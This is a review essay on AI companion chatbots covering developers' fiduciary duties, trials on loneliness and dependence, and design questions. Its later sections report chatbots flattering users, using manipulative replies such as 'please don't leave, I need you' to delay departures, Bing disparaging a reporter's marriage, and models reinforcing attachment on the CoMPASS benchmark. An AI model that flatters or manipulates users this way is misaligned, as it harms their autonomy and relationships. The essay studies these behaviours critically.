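Earp and colleagues' comparison with a nanny doesn't fit here. Parents who dislike a nanny's temperament can give her instructions or hire someone else, but they can't rewrite her as a developer can rewrite a chatbot. Lange prefers a comparison with *Cyrano de Bergerac*, the play in which Cyrano feeds Christian the words that win Roxane. Even if Roxane knew this, she couldn't hold Cyrano to those words by talking to Christian. Similarly, the girl can complain to the chatbot about an update, but it was the developer who made it.

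Lange argues that it is wrong to combine this power with a design that invites the norms of friendship. The power alone is not wrong, since a novelist has it over characters whom readers love. His first premise is that people who deliberately get others to rely on them take on obligations, whatever they formally promised. For example, a financial adviser who has spent months winning a client's confidence can't excuse herself by saying that the client chose to trust her. If her firm scripted the approach, the firm has obligations too.

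His second premise is that it is a separate wrong to create a setting that gives people reason to expect what it cannot provide. Doing so would be wrong even if the firm gave notice of every change and kept every contract. Lange calls the wrong *pro tanto*, meaning there is a weighty reason against such a design, but other reasons can outweigh it. Relief for someone who is severely isolated might be one such reason.

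After the quarrel, the girl's friends can apologise for leaving her out or tell her that she is being unfair, and she can hold them to what they say. She can't do the same with the chatbot if an update makes it brisk, because nobody in the conversation had committed to anything, which Lange calls normative hollowing. The people who decide what happens to what she confides are outside the conversation, where she can't confront them as she could a friend (displaced vulnerability). The chatbot can produce an apology, but it didn't decide on the change and can't rule out another (structural irreconcilability).

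She turned a homework tool into a confidant herself, but Lange argues that a developer has in effect cultivated such use if it can foresee it and lets it continue. The wrong is less serious in such cases, but the developer must either steer users away or accept the obligations that come with letting them stay. Steering her away would be easier to justify in the first week than on the thirtieth night, when she has few other people left to talk to.

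The argument is weakest where it treats users' expectations as warranted. Most users know that a company runs the chatbot and can change it. Lange answers that the design makes users expect commitment anyway, and is meant to keep this knowledge from governing how they engage. But a companion might make people feel they have been promised something when they haven't, just as a horror film frightens viewers without giving them reason to think they are in danger. An adult who knowingly treats the relationship as make-believe seems to have little to complain about. The argument is much stronger if the chatbot says outright that it will always be there, or if the user is 16 and still learning what she can expect from a friend.

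Lange's remedies overlap with the fiduciary measures. They include promising only what the developer will stand behind, having outsiders review updates, and giving users notice of changes. He says these can reduce the problem but not remove it, because the person who can answer for the change remains outside the conversation.

### Objections to treating developers as fiduciaries

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, criticized Balkin's proposal before anyone applied it to companions. In a *Symposium* on the article, they explained that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, who often gain from what is bad for users. Unlike doctors, who need their patients' secrets to treat them, Facebook doesn't need to track people to connect them. Users can hardly give informed consent to data collection that most of them don't know about.

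The point about doctors is weaker against a chatbot, because the chatbot gives the girl individual advice based on what she tells it. The point about consent is as strong as before, since she agreed only to use a homework tool.

Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* has a good reply to the objection that duties to users would conflict with duties to shareholders. Company law in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires directors to obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable. A legal duty to users would therefore limit what directors may do for shareholders, as similar duties already do in financial services. Tuch adds that a company's strong self-interest is a reason to impose fiduciary duties, since they exist to restrain it.

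This reply works only if the duty is a legal one. Lange offers his framework as a guide to how companies should organise themselves, so a director who gave up revenue for the girl's sake couldn't tell shareholders that the law required it. A bill introduced in the North Carolina General Assembly, *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), would change that by imposing a "duty of loyalty" under which companies must put users' psychological well-being before engagement.

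Khan and Pozen also feared that fiduciary duties would lead to complacency and displace stronger reforms, such as action against Facebook's business model and market dominance. Balkin and Lange reply that they want fiduciary duties alongside other regulation, but legislators may still prefer to enact only the fiduciary duties.

One alternative is to treat chatbots as defective products. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) would make companies liable for any injury that their chatbots cause, even if they took all reasonable care. A user would have to prove an injury, but not disloyalty. The girl may have no injury that a court would recognise, but on the fiduciary account, her developer can already be faulted for how it made its decisions. A legislature could adopt both approaches.

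The contractarian view, which Lange attributes to the legal scholars Easterbrook and Fischel, is that fiduciary duties are only default contract terms, the ones the parties would have agreed on if they had bargained. On this view, a developer could presumably remove them in its terms of service. Lange doesn't try to settle the dispute and claims only that a developer's duties go beyond the terms the user actually accepted.

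Even a contractarian should hesitate over the girl's case, because it is hard to imagine that she would, if fully informed, agree to a confidant tuned to keep her up at night. The contractarian's argument is stronger for an adult who knowingly accepts a companion tuned for engagement in return for a lower price. Marks argues that companies shouldn't be able to cultivate the trust people place in a fiduciary while using boilerplate to disclaim a fiduciary's responsibility.

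Neither of Lange's arguments fully covers companions that people run at home on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. No company can rewrite such a companion from outside, so a user who controls it is not subject to the revision power. Lange leaves open whether the original developer, the person running the model or nobody owes the fiduciary duties.

His principle that duties follow control suggests part of an answer. If the girl's older brother ran the model for her, he would hold the power to change it. The original developer would still have shaped the model's habits, including any sycophancy, so it seems fair to expect the developer to be candid about them when releasing the model. The girl would be protected from unwanted updates, but no developer would be watching for gradual harm, so she would lose whatever protection that monitoring might have given her.

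Monitoring gives a developer more power because, as Lange concedes, the developer has to observe the girl more closely to detect what she can't see. He relies on independent reviewers to keep this power in check. He also says a developer may limit what it can see to protect privacy, but not to keep itself ignorant. Since only the developer's motives distinguish these cases, he wants it to document them.

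A duty of confidentiality, which Balkin and Marks both list but which is not among Lange's four duties, would set a firmer limit. If the developer learned something while protecting the girl, it could not use that information to sell her things.

Aggregate monitoring is of limited help in individual cases. If it showed that many teenagers talk to the chatbot every night and see less of their friends, the developer might be justified in changing the chatbot for all of them, but it still wouldn't know whether a particular girl is withdrawing because of the chatbot or avoiding friends who bully her. To meet its duty to investigate, a developer needs measures that distinguish harm from heavy use.

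## Measuring whether a companion helps or harms its users

Developers and regulators have to look at what happens in users' lives to tell whether a companion helps or harms them, because usage time can be the same in both cases. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for an hour a night may be rehearsing an apology to a friend or avoiding all her friends.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | A sign of harm |
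|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Agreement with statements such as "I feel left out" | It rises over months, compared with similar people |
| Wellbeing | Questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and satisfaction with life | It falls, or improves less than it would have with other help |
| Emotional dependence | Sadness when conversations end; wish to return | It grows while enjoyment shrinks |
| Social displacement | Number of people met, and time spent with them in person | Both fall because of the chatbot |

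The choice of comparison group matters as much as the questionnaire. The girl who stopped eating lunch with her friends might have done so without a chatbot. Randomly assigning who gets the chatbot addresses this problem because the groups then start out alike on average. In a survey that compares users with non-users, the groups may differ from the start, since lonely people may be more likely to become users.

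### Relief after fifteen minutes

The best evidence that companions help concerns the minutes just after a conversation. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned adults to different activities for 15 minutes and asked how lonely they felt before and after, on a 100-point scale. Among the 54 who chatted with an AI companion, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8. It fell about as much among those who chatted with another participant, did not change significantly among those who watched YouTube, and rose among those who did nothing. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, but found similar results when they included those people.

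In a second experiment, 314 adults completed a 15-minute chat every day for a week. Their loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, a fall of 0.20 standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary, was about 30 points.

The relief did not build up over the week. Loneliness declined in the chatbot group, but about as fast in a control group that only answered the questions. De Freitas (2026) himself describes the relief as acute and not durable in a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*.

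A further experiment with 1,381 adults compared a caring companion with an assistant that ran on the same model but was told to stay formal and unemotional. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, mainly because people felt heard by the companion. This is good evidence that warmth helps reduce loneliness in a single session, but weaker evidence that companion apps outperform general chatbots, since many people already find ChatGPT warm enough to confide in.

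### What changes over weeks

A 15-minute test of a companion takes place while it is still new to users, before they have had time to grow attached or see less of their friends. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference longer exposure makes.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to five versions of one general-purpose model, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points.

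Attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month, users of the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and they finished the trial more interested in having an AI companion in future. Among 1,506 other people who had only one conversation, the warm versions did not increase this interest a month later. A one-session test would therefore have measured the appeal at its peak without detecting the attachment.

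The researchers detected no lasting benefit from warmth. Emotional health differed by 0.00 SD between the warm and cold groups (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). This interval is narrow enough to rule out all but very small effects in either direction, so the sample was large enough to detect a bigger one.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who grew sadder at parting while liking the chatbot less, a pattern they treat as a possible sign of dependence. It appeared in 23% of participants. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. When a warm version was combined with emotional topics, it was one more person for every 11. Much of the sadness appeared in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret about the ending.

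Everyone in this trial had a chatbot, so it can show the effect of warmth but not the effect of having a chatbot at all. Another four-week trial has the same limitation. Researchers varied whether people typed or spoke to a chatbot and what they talked about, and tracked loneliness, socialising and dependence. Participants largely chose how long to talk, so any link between heavier use and loneliness in such a trial is a correlation, even though the trial is randomised.

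Trials with a group that used no chatbot have had mixed results:

- Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. But a simple comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm.
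- Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned university students to a supportive chatbot, a randomly chosen fellow student or a journal. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, loneliness fell most with the fellow student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. De Freitas objects that the student pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, but this does not explain why the chatbot failed to beat the journal.
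- A six-week trial among US college students, which De Freitas also reviews, found that an AI wellness app reduced loneliness and made students feel more connected to their university. Its control group did nothing in the app's place.

These results are compatible, because using a chatbot may help more than doing nothing but no more than writing in a notebook. A developer that compares its product only with doing nothing is using the test that is easiest to pass.

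### Taking the assistant away

Most people who might join a trial today already use AI, so it is hard to find a group that has never used it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested the effect of taking AI away. The study randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked the main services.

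Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that abstained for fourteen days than in the one-day control group. If loneliness scores are normally distributed and the whole distribution shifts by that amount, about 54% of the fourteen-day group would be less lonely than the control average, compared with 50% of the control group. On the 100-point scale that De Freitas and colleagues used, the change would be about 3 points, half the drop people reported just after a chat.

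The 54% figure doesn't show how many people benefited from abstaining, because a small change in everyone would produce the same average as a large change in one person in ten. The estimate is also imprecise, since the reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, which corresponds to a range from just over 50% of abstainers to about 57%.

Two weeks after the experiment, when participants were free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16 SD, or about 56% when interpreted the same way. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing at either point.

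The abstainers also met more people in person. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT, although in 42% of their comments they reported little or no change in their social lives. This is causal evidence that using a chatbot can displace social contact, but it comes from a general assistant that 84% of participants used mainly for productivity. Only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The finding therefore gives as much reason to worry about the girl's homework help as about her nightly confidences, because she may be asking the chatbot questions she would otherwise have asked a classmate.

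The experiment's results call for caution. The researchers admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out those who depended on it most. Participants knew which group they were in, and 86% of the abstainers finished the last survey, compared with 74% of the control group. Nearly a fifth of the abstainers who finished had used AI during the ban, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller than that of full abstinence.

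### Whether loneliness leads to use or follows it

Studies that follow people for a year can catch slower changes than any of these trials, but without random assignment they can't establish what caused them. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. They asked about social use of chatbots in general, including advice on life decisions, not about any one companion app. In *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Hedrih (2026) reports that 2,149 people took part, 979 completed all four surveys, and 26% to 30% used chatbots socially at any one time.

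The answer depended on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, feeling more isolated predicted more chatbot use four months later, and more chatbot use predicted feeling more isolated later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted later use, but use did not predict a later loss of connection. Dunn attributes the difference to social connection being a more stable trait, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly shift. That may be right, but a result found on one question and not on a fuller scale is weak evidence that chatbots cause loneliness. Folk and Dunn themselves call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger, because that result appeared on both measures.

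Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain so. At the second survey, people one standard deviation (SD) higher in intensity of use scored 0.17 SD lower on time spent with others in person, and people one SD higher on time with others scored about 0.14 SD higher on wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association between use and wellbeing, through time with others, of about −0.02 SD. Intensity of use at the first survey had no significant direct association with wellbeing a year later.

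An association of 0.02 SD is tiny, and its causal direction is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured time with others only at the second survey, together with current use and wellbeing, so people may have talked to Character.AI because they had nobody to see that month. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* warns that in single-survey research, a statistical path from one variable to another does not show which came first.

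The study also lost 63% of its sample. How much this matters depends on who left. Suppose that 1,200 people take the first survey, half of them heavy users and half light, and that half of each group becomes unhappier over the year, so heavy use has no effect. Suppose also that the heavy users who became unhappier are more eager to talk about their experience, so 45% of them answer the second survey, compared with only 30% of the other heavy users. Among light users, 37% answer it, whether or not they have become unhappier.

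| | Took first survey | Returned | Returned and unhappier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 600 | 225 | 135 (60%) |
| Light users | 600 | 222 | 111 (50%) |

The researchers kept 37% of their sample, and among those who remained, heavy use appears to make people unhappier. Dropout could create this pattern if unhappy heavy users were more likely to stay in the study, or hide a real harm if happy ones were. Comparing the first survey answers of those who stayed and those who left can't detect this bias, because the groups differ in what happened to them afterwards.

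In the real study, users with higher wellbeing were less likely to return for the second survey, and so were heavier users. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among everyone in the first survey and 4.41 among those in the second, but these averages cover different sets of people, so they don't show that users became less satisfied. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured but acknowledged that they couldn't correct for others. Around 700 of the 743 people who dropped out had stopped using Prolific, the website that recruited them, which is somewhat reassuring because their leaving may have had little to do with Character.AI. The study is still a reason to run a trial, but it is much too uncertain to serve as an estimate of harm.

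### Why results differ between users

An average effect near zero can conceal serious harm to some users. If a companion makes one user in five lonelier by 0.4 SD and the other four less lonely by 0.1 SD each, the average change is zero. Several studies, all correlational, have tried to identify who might be in the smaller group.

The link between companion use and wellbeing seems to depend on whether users have other people to turn to, but studies differ on the direction. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions. This research comes from the same laboratory as the studies by Zhao and Zhang, so the three are not fully independent. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling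 older adults*, older people in the Chinese city of Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely, and the difference was larger for those with fewer human connections. Among the users, however, greater emotional dependence went with more loneliness.

One possible explanation is that a widow with few visitors has little human contact for a chatbot to displace, while a young person who avoids others still has friendships to lose. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* is consistent with this. Students who felt supported by a chatbot were later less lonely in one respect, but feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about socialising, which predicted more loneliness. When students also had support from people in their lives, the link to less loneliness was stronger and the link to more loneliness through anxiety was weaker. On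 this evidence, the young person would gain more from the chatbot if they had kept their friends.

The result also depends on which question users are asked. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 adults who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who felt intimately bonded with it. Three-quarters of them used a general-purpose chatbot as their companion. The closer the bond, the more the AI met their need to feel cared for, but closeness was only weakly associated with loneliness. Users may therefore tell a developer that their companion makes them feel cared for even though they are as lonely as before.

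### How little is known about minors

None of the trials above tested how weeks of companion use affect people under 18. Most of the debate about AI companions concerns teenagers, but nearly all the causal evidence comes from adults, some of them university students.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, calls studies that follow adolescents over time "especially limited". It describes one from China in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This matches the better-supported part of Folk and Dunn's findings, that distress comes before use. It doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because a single observational study can miss harm to a minority of users.

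In *I am here for you* (2025), researchers showed adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents chatbot replies in two styles, one friend-like and the other open about coming from a machine. The friend-like style appealed to the adolescents, especially the socially and emotionally vulnerable. The experiment measured their preferences, and Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that, at least for adults, early preference poorly predicts later benefit.

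Teenagers' accounts reveal harms that a questionnaire might miss. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. Users described comfort and practice at relationships, but also dependence, disrupted schoolwork and chatbots taking the place of people. Knowing that the AI was artificial did not protect them from guilt or grief. This weakens Shevlin's suggestion that a knowing, "ironic" attitude makes attachment safer. However, people who post about a problem are not typical users, and the posts can't show how common these problems are.

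### What an adequate study would look like

A developer that wants to know whether its general chatbot makes teenagers lonelier could recruit teenagers who already confide in it, with their consent and their parents'. This would avoid giving a companion to lonely children who don't have one, which would be hard to justify. Researchers would randomly assign participants to keep the current chatbot, use a version that more often encourages them to talk to people, or take a break from AI and have a journal or regular chats with another teenager instead. The researchers would need a plan for helping anyone in danger, and rules for ending the trial early if one group did clearly worse.

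The researchers would measure loneliness, wellbeing, dependence and time with other people at the start, every month for at least six months, and again some months after the trial. The six-month minimum is a judgement, based on evidence that British adults showed attachment within four weeks, which was too short a period to show what happened to it afterwards. The researchers should analyse all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, including those who break the rules. They should also make an extra effort to trace a random sample of the teenagers who drop out, to learn whether dropouts fared differently.

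The number of participants a trial needs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, with a 5% risk of a false positive, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people. That is about 390 for a difference of 0.20 SD and 1,570 for 0.10 SD. A trial with three groups of 1,570 needs about 4,700 teenagers, or 5,900 at the start if a fifth drop out. Testing whether those with few friends respond differently takes roughly four times as many, for a difference of the same size between two equal halves of the sample. Few universities could recruit that many people, but a company with millions of users could. Because the company has an interest in the result, outside researchers should hold the data and publish the analysis plan in advance.

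The plan should also state how much harm would be unacceptable, and the developer should have to show that the true effect is smaller than that. If the developer only had to report "no significant harm", a small study would give it the best chance of passing. Suppose the limit is a rise in loneliness of 0.10 SD. If a trial with 183 participants found no difference, its confidence interval would extend about 0.29 SD either way, so the chatbot could still be causing nearly three times the permitted harm. With 1,570 participants in each group, the interval would extend only about 0.07 SD, and the same result would rule out a rise above the limit.

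## Deciding how human, agreeable and hard to leave a companion may be

Developers have to decide whether a chatbot claims to have feelings, how readily it agrees with people and how it responds when they want to leave. They have to decide before a trial can show whether the chatbot harms teenagers, because a long enough trial would take most of a year. Experiments already give good guidance on flattery and goodbyes, but much less on memory and notifications.

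### Feelings, an invented past and friendship

Changing a few words in a reply can change what it encourages someone to do next, even when the advice barely changes. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) describes the iRAISE Lab, a two-day workshop where AI companies' staff and child-development specialists wrote contrasting replies to the same message. In one exercise, a teenager has fought with a best friend who gets jealous of other friends.

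Both replies recommend that the teenager talk to the friend when they are both calm, and both offer the same tactful wording. The plainer reply ends by suggesting the teenager talk to a trusted adult if they feel stuck. The more intense one adds "I went through jealousy in friendships at your age" and "I'm here with you", and ends by asking the teenager to report what the friend says so that the teenager and the companion can plan the next message together.

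The participants judged the second style riskier. Neugnot-Cerioli treats the advice in both replies as the same, but the second leaves out the trusted adult, which may explain part of the difference. The exercise also records experts' opinions rather than teenagers' reactions. Still, it separates several cues that a developer can adjust one at a time.

Language models readily produce *claims of feeling* because human writing is full of them and raters tend to like warmth. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, warm, relationship-seeking versions of a chatbot left people sadder at parting without improving their emotional health. However, the trial varied the chatbot's whole manner, so it doesn't show the effect of emotion words alone. A defensible default is for the chatbot to comment on the user's situation ("That sounds painful") rather than claim feelings of its own ("I'm heartbroken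 for you"). The workshop's participants couldn't agree on how much empathetic language to allow, or on phrases such as "I want to help", which are hard to avoid in ordinary English.

An *invented past* is easier to judge. The chatbot was never a teenager, so its story makes the advice seem to come from experience it doesn't have. It could offer the same comfort truthfully by saying "Many people find jealousy hard at your age." A chatbot should invent a past only in fiction that the user has asked for.

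*Friendship language* ranges from a friendly tone to claims of exclusivity such as "only I understand you". The workshop participants wanted a firm ban on such claims for users under 18. There seems to be little reason to use them with adults either, since they make the user's other relationships look worse, and a chatbot can be friendly without comparing itself to the people in the user's life. A developer can test for this by collecting the chatbot's replies about friends and relatives and counting how many direct the user back to those people and how many only encourage more chat.

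### Flattery and agreement

The evidence on sycophancy is stronger. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. When Reddit readers had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time. The Decoder describes a person who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

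The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 adults. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. After eight exchanges, those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves, on a seven-point scale, about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends than those with the critical one. They also trusted their chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again, so a developer relying on user ratings would have judged it the better product.

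Without a neutral chatbot for comparison, the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. One study followed participants over time and included both a neutral chatbot and a group without AI. The effect in the paper's title suggests that the 16-year-old who quarrelled over the concert could drift from her friends even if the chatbot never criticised them, because a friend who argues back may come to seem like hard work if the chatbot always agrees with her.

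Developers can make a chatbot less sycophantic without making it colder. Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately from agreement and found that warmth had no significant effect on how people judged their own conduct. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. When people rated chatbots built to be high or low in sycophancy, their ratings of the two kinds differed by more than 2 standard deviations on uncritical agreement but by less than half a standard deviation on excitement.

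A defensible chatbot can therefore be cheerful, provided it also considers the absent person's perspective. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies mentioned that perspective less often, so developers can measure how often a chatbot mentions it. A chatbot that always disagreed would be no better, since the girl may be right about her friends.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

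A company can release a sycophantic model despite testing it, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of a user made the flattery worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that memory did so generally.

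Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But the company had no launch test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on that approval when it launched the update, but approval is weak evidence that a model isn't sycophantic, because users may like a model that pleases them too much.

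By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good, and to announce even subtle updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI rightly said that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. But a choice of personalities wouldn't have fixed this failure, because many people would have chosen the flattering one.

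### Memory prompts and notifications

A memory prompt is a reply that brings up something the software stored earlier, such as a user's job interview, so that she doesn't have to explain it again. The companion can do this without pretending that it has been thinking about her. It can say "You mentioned an interview today. How did it go?" instead of "I've been nervous for you all day", which uses the same stored note but makes a false claim.

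What the software stores also matters. If it records that the 16-year-old's friends left her out, but not that one of them later apologised, every evening's conversation will start from the grievance. A defensible system would also record the apology, let her correct the note, and mention the quarrel only if she brings it up or has asked for a reminder.

Notifications reach people who have already stopped talking to their companion. A reminder to prepare for an interview serves a purpose the user chose, but "Sam misses you" mainly serves the developer's interest in bringing the user back. A companion's notifications should be off until the user turns them on, and their purpose should be clear. This recommendation rests partly on experiments about goodbyes, where messages also reach people who are trying to stop.

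### What happens when the user says goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye to the chatbot in 12% to 23% of conversations on three systems, and in more than half of the longest ones. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to give a system a chance to delay them.

The researchers sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps, after four exchanges in which GPT-4o played the user. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used an emotionally manipulative tactic, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The wellness app Flourish produced none. The audit can't show that anyone at the other companies intended this, since a model may have learned these tactics from fiction. But Flourish's result suggests that developers can avoid them.

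In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In another, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
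| "No, you're not going", with a grab at the arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

The promise of "one more thing" kept people talking by making them curious, while the other tactics drew extra messages partly by making them angry. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had written back. In three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied politely, with some reassuring the chatbot. In another experiment, the promise of "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

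The hook kept people longest but did not make them want to quit the app any more than a neutral goodbye did. A company that judged messages only by complaints and cancellations would therefore drop the needy lines and keep the hook. A developer with a duty of loyalty has to judge a message by its purpose, and the hook's purpose is to delay someone who has decided to leave.

When a user leaves, the defensible design is for the companion to say a short goodbye without asking a new question or hinting that it has more to tell, unless the user may be in danger. A developer can check for this by repeating the audit on its own product. The experiments measured only the next few minutes, so they don't show whether goodbyes that try to keep people talking make them more dependent over months.

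### Tracing a harmful trait to its causes

Clinging when the user says goodbye is one sign of a broader trait that *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) calls high attachment anxiety. A companion with this trait behaves like an insecure partner who needs constant reassurance and resents the user's other relationships. For example, when the reporter Kevin Roose mentioned a Valentine's dinner with his wife, an early Bing chatbot told him that his marriage was unhappy and that he was in love with the chatbot.

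Their framework links a companion's trait to its possible causes in the design and to the harm it may do. Attachment anxiety could come from training data, since novels and online forums often depict jealous lovers. Training for engagement could reinforce it if pleading keeps people talking. Designers who want a believable character may also add jealousy on purpose, and some users seek it out. Character.AI, for example, has offered a character called "possessive boyfriend". Each cause calls for a different remedy. Better training examples would help with the first, but they would do little if the developer kept training the model to maximise the time users spend with it.

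A user might turn down invitations to avoid upsetting the companion. That would reduce her autonomy and weaken her friendships, and it could make her less happy.

Knox and colleagues consider a companion harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would be either with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is demanding, because almost any product could be better. But it means a developer cannot excuse a companion that acts jealous by saying a lonely man would be lonelier without it, if one that encouraged him to see his friends would have served him better.

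In one of the suggested alternative replies, the companion says that the user's other relationships give it "calm", which replaces an invented jealousy with an invented contentment. In another, it promises "I'll be here when you get back", which the developer may not be able to guarantee. "Enjoy your time with friends" would be enough.

The links in the framework are hypotheses. The farewell experiments support one of them, that users stay longer when a companion pleads with them, but don't show that a needy companion makes people see less of their friends. To test that, researchers could randomly assign adults to a needy or an encouraging companion and compare how often each group met other people.

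### Testing behaviour over many turns

A chatbot may handle a single affectionate message well but give in when the affection grows over a long conversation. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests for this. A language model plays one of four adults, such as a recently widowed man of 58 looking for something to do. The conversation starts on an ordinary subject and runs for up to 12 turns, each a message and a reply.

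In the control condition, the simulated user stays emotionally distant. In the others, the user increasingly treats the chatbot as human, expresses attachment to it, depends on it, or does all three. The user persists even when the chatbot objects.

Another model scores every reply on seven signals, from 0 for maintaining a boundary to 3 for actively reinforcing the attachment. On the dependence signals, ordinary empathy towards a distressed user scores a neutral 1. The researchers tested eight models that were free to consumers in April 2026, producing 800 conversations. The table gives average scores across all five conditions.

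| Model | Accepts human attributes | Returns affection | Reinforces dependence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
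| Older Grok Fast | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

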